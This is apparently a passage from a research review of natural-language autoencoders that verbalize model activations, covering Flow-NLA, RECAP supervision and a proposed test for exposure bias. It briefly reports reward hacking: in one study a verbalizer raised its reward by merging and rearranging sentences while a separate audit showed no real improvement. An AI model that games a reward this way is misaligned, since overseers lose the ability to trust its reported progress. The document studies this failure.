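
An informal forum post about an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B describes a version of this reward that takes less compute. The reward is the share of names, numbers and quotations in a description that also appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. This suggests that an NLA can become more accurate without reconstructing activations any worse. But the reported measure is the reward itself, which also rises if the verbalizer names fewer things or copies words from the source. The post compares the result with the NLA before the extra steps, not with one trained equally long without the new reward. This single anonymous experiment justifies little more than trying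 the method in a controlled study.

### Flow-NLA and partial information

Lek and colleagues kept the source text out of the reward and changed how the reconstructor uses a description. They start from the example with four equally likely compass directions, where learning that the activation points either east or west doesn't help a reconstructor that must give a single answer.

In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

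$$x = aH + b\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

where *H* is the activation and ε is random noise. In the paper's example, the activation points east, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy lies at (0.55, 0.5) after rescaling, roughly midway between east and north. With noise of the size they assume (*b*/*a* = 0.6), the reconstructor should give east a probability of 51% and north 44%. Its best estimate lies between the two, with a squared error of 0.44. If the description rules out north and south, the probability of east rises to about 96% and the error falls to 0.01. The same partial information that was worthless before now earns a reward.

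The size of the benefit depends on the amount of noise. With almost no noise, the copy gives the activation away and the description adds nothing. With almost pure noise, the reconstructor is back to guessing the average. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the error over a range of noise levels:

$$R = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x, \lambda, z)\|^2\, d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

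Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise given the description *z*. In the compass example, ruling out two of the four directions raises this reward by about log 2 on average, the information gained by halving the number of options.

The verbalizer trains on its own text under both rewards. The table shows results from late in training. Classification is a judge's accuracy in answering questions about the source's topic, tense and similar properties using only the description.

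| Target model | Bad claims, ordinary NLA | Bad claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, ordinary NLA | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer bad claims on all three models with little change in classification. The share of bad claims ended near or below its level after the warm start, so the method mostly prevented the usual deterioration, but a majority of claims were still unsupported or contradicted. It isn't clear why the new reward would make claims more accurate, since any wording that makes the activation easier to predict still raises it. Lek and colleagues also acknowledge that the runs differed in other ways, so they can't attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

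### Putting the facts into the activation

If a verbalizer invents details because the activation lacks them, training the verbalizer differently can't supply them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changes the model under study instead.

The paper begins with an audit of the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit replaces one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original descriptions scored 0.84, but replacing a claim made a difference of more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to encode. Even so, most single claims seem to have little effect on the score.

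Dingeto then tried to reward the verbalizer for claims that reconstruction depends on, once by keeping only its best samples and once with GRPO. Both methods trained the verbalizer on its own text, and both raised the reward without improving the results of a separate audit. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

The method that worked is decodability supervision, which Dingeto calls RECAP. While the target model trains, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to make them succeed:

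$$L = L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{classifiers}}$$

The weight *w* sets how much the classifiers matter compared with ordinary next-token prediction. After this training, a new verbalizer learns to describe the activations in the usual way.

Verbalizers trained with the classifiers reported the chosen facts correctly almost 100% of the time in artificial stories with known facts. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the facts were whether certain words had occurred in the recent text. The verbalizer was right about 44 to 46% of the words it reported, compared with 6% for a model trained without the classifiers. It also reported 29% of the words that were present, compared with 7% for the other model.

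Both verbalizers had the same training, so the improvement must come from what the activations contain. This is good evidence that missing or hard-to-read information causes many false claims, at least in a very small model, but it doesn't account for all of them. A fresh linear classifier that read the same activations and reported the same share of the words present was right about 80% of the time, so the verbalizer was still misreporting facts that could be read from the activations. Exposure bias could cause some of that gap, but so could a verbalizer that reads the vector poorly from its first word. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap.

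The method has limited use in an audit. Developers must choose the facts in advance and keep training the model to preserve them, since the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning. Nobody can apply it to a finished model whose objectives are in doubt.

### What the comparisons leave open

Training a verbalizer on its own text is not enough to make it truthful. False claims stayed level or became more common when the reward was for reconstruction, and became rarer when it was for accuracy. The verbalizer generated its own training text in both cases, so what the reward measures evidently matters more than the source of the prefixes.

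None of these comparisons measures exposure bias. Those that changed the prefixes, such as the one between the warm start and reinforcement learning, also changed the objective and the amount of training. Those meant to change only the reward, such as the one with Flow-NLA, used prefixes from the verbalizer throughout. A verbalizer could stop making any errors caused by drift and still make more false claims overall because the reward favours them.

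No published study appears to have measured exposure bias in an activation verbalizer directly, so the nearest evidence comes from other decoders. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) examines 1,500 captions that the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 wrote for photographs. Among claims that mention an object, 6.7% of first claims included one that wasn't in the photograph, compared with 10.5% of second claims, 13.6% of third claims and 19.9% of later ones. Exposure bias would produce this pattern, but so would mentioning the most obvious objects first and small or doubtful ones later.

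*From Architecture to Output* (2026) edited the prefix in ordinary language models. Changing one fact that a model had already committed to reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. This shows that later claims depend on earlier ones. But the paper acknowledges that any change might have interrupted the original line of elaboration, and that some of the later errors might have been independent inventions that the new prefix made less likely.

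### A direct measurement

A direct test could combine these two approaches. For each activation, the verbalizer would continue from one, two or more of its own claims, and separately from the same number of claims in a reference description. A judge with access to the source would check only the next new claim. If the verbalizer has exposure bias, that claim should be true more often after a reference prefix, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

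NLA descriptions tend to start with the general topic and end with the last token, which they usually quote correctly, so the kind of claim varies with its position. Accuracy could therefore fall and then rise along a description for reasons unrelated to exposure bias. A test for exposure bias should compare claims of the same kind at different positions, such as names with names.

A more serious problem is that a true prefix, such as one that names the right king, reveals facts about the source. The experiment therefore needs a control in which the prefix stays the same but the activation comes from an unrelated text. The invented figures below show how often the next claim might be true in each case.

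| Prefix | Right activation | Unrelated activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Verbalizer's own, case A | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| Verbalizer's own, case B | 35% | 33% | 2 points |

In both cases, the next claim is true 25 percentage points more often after the reference prefix than after the verbalizer's own. In case A, the right activation helps at least as much after the verbalizer's own prefix as after the reference prefix. The gap there arises because the reference prefix contains more information about the source, although it looks like severe exposure bias. In case B, the activation makes almost no difference once the verbalizer is continuing its own text, as exposure bias would predict.

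An unrelated activation might do more than remove information, since the verbalizer may start describing the text that activation came from. Repeating the control with an average activation would show how much this matters. The difference could also be small simply because the verbalizer has already written down everything it could read from the original activation. The test should therefore focus on facts that the prefix doesn't mention and that a separate classifier can read from the activation. This would also exclude errors caused by details missing from the activation.

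A clear result like case B would show that the verbalizer makes too little use of the activation after its own prefixes, but not that teacher forcing is the cause. To test this, developers could train two verbalizers on the same activations for the same number of steps, one on reference prefixes and the other on prefixes it generated itself. The second would need a suitable target after each of its mistakes. Such targets are usually hard to get when applying DAgger to text, but here a language model given the source could write them. If the verbalizer began with "Chinese imperial history", the target could be a sentence that returns to Korea. The same language model should write the next claim for both verbalizers, so that they differ only in their prefixes.
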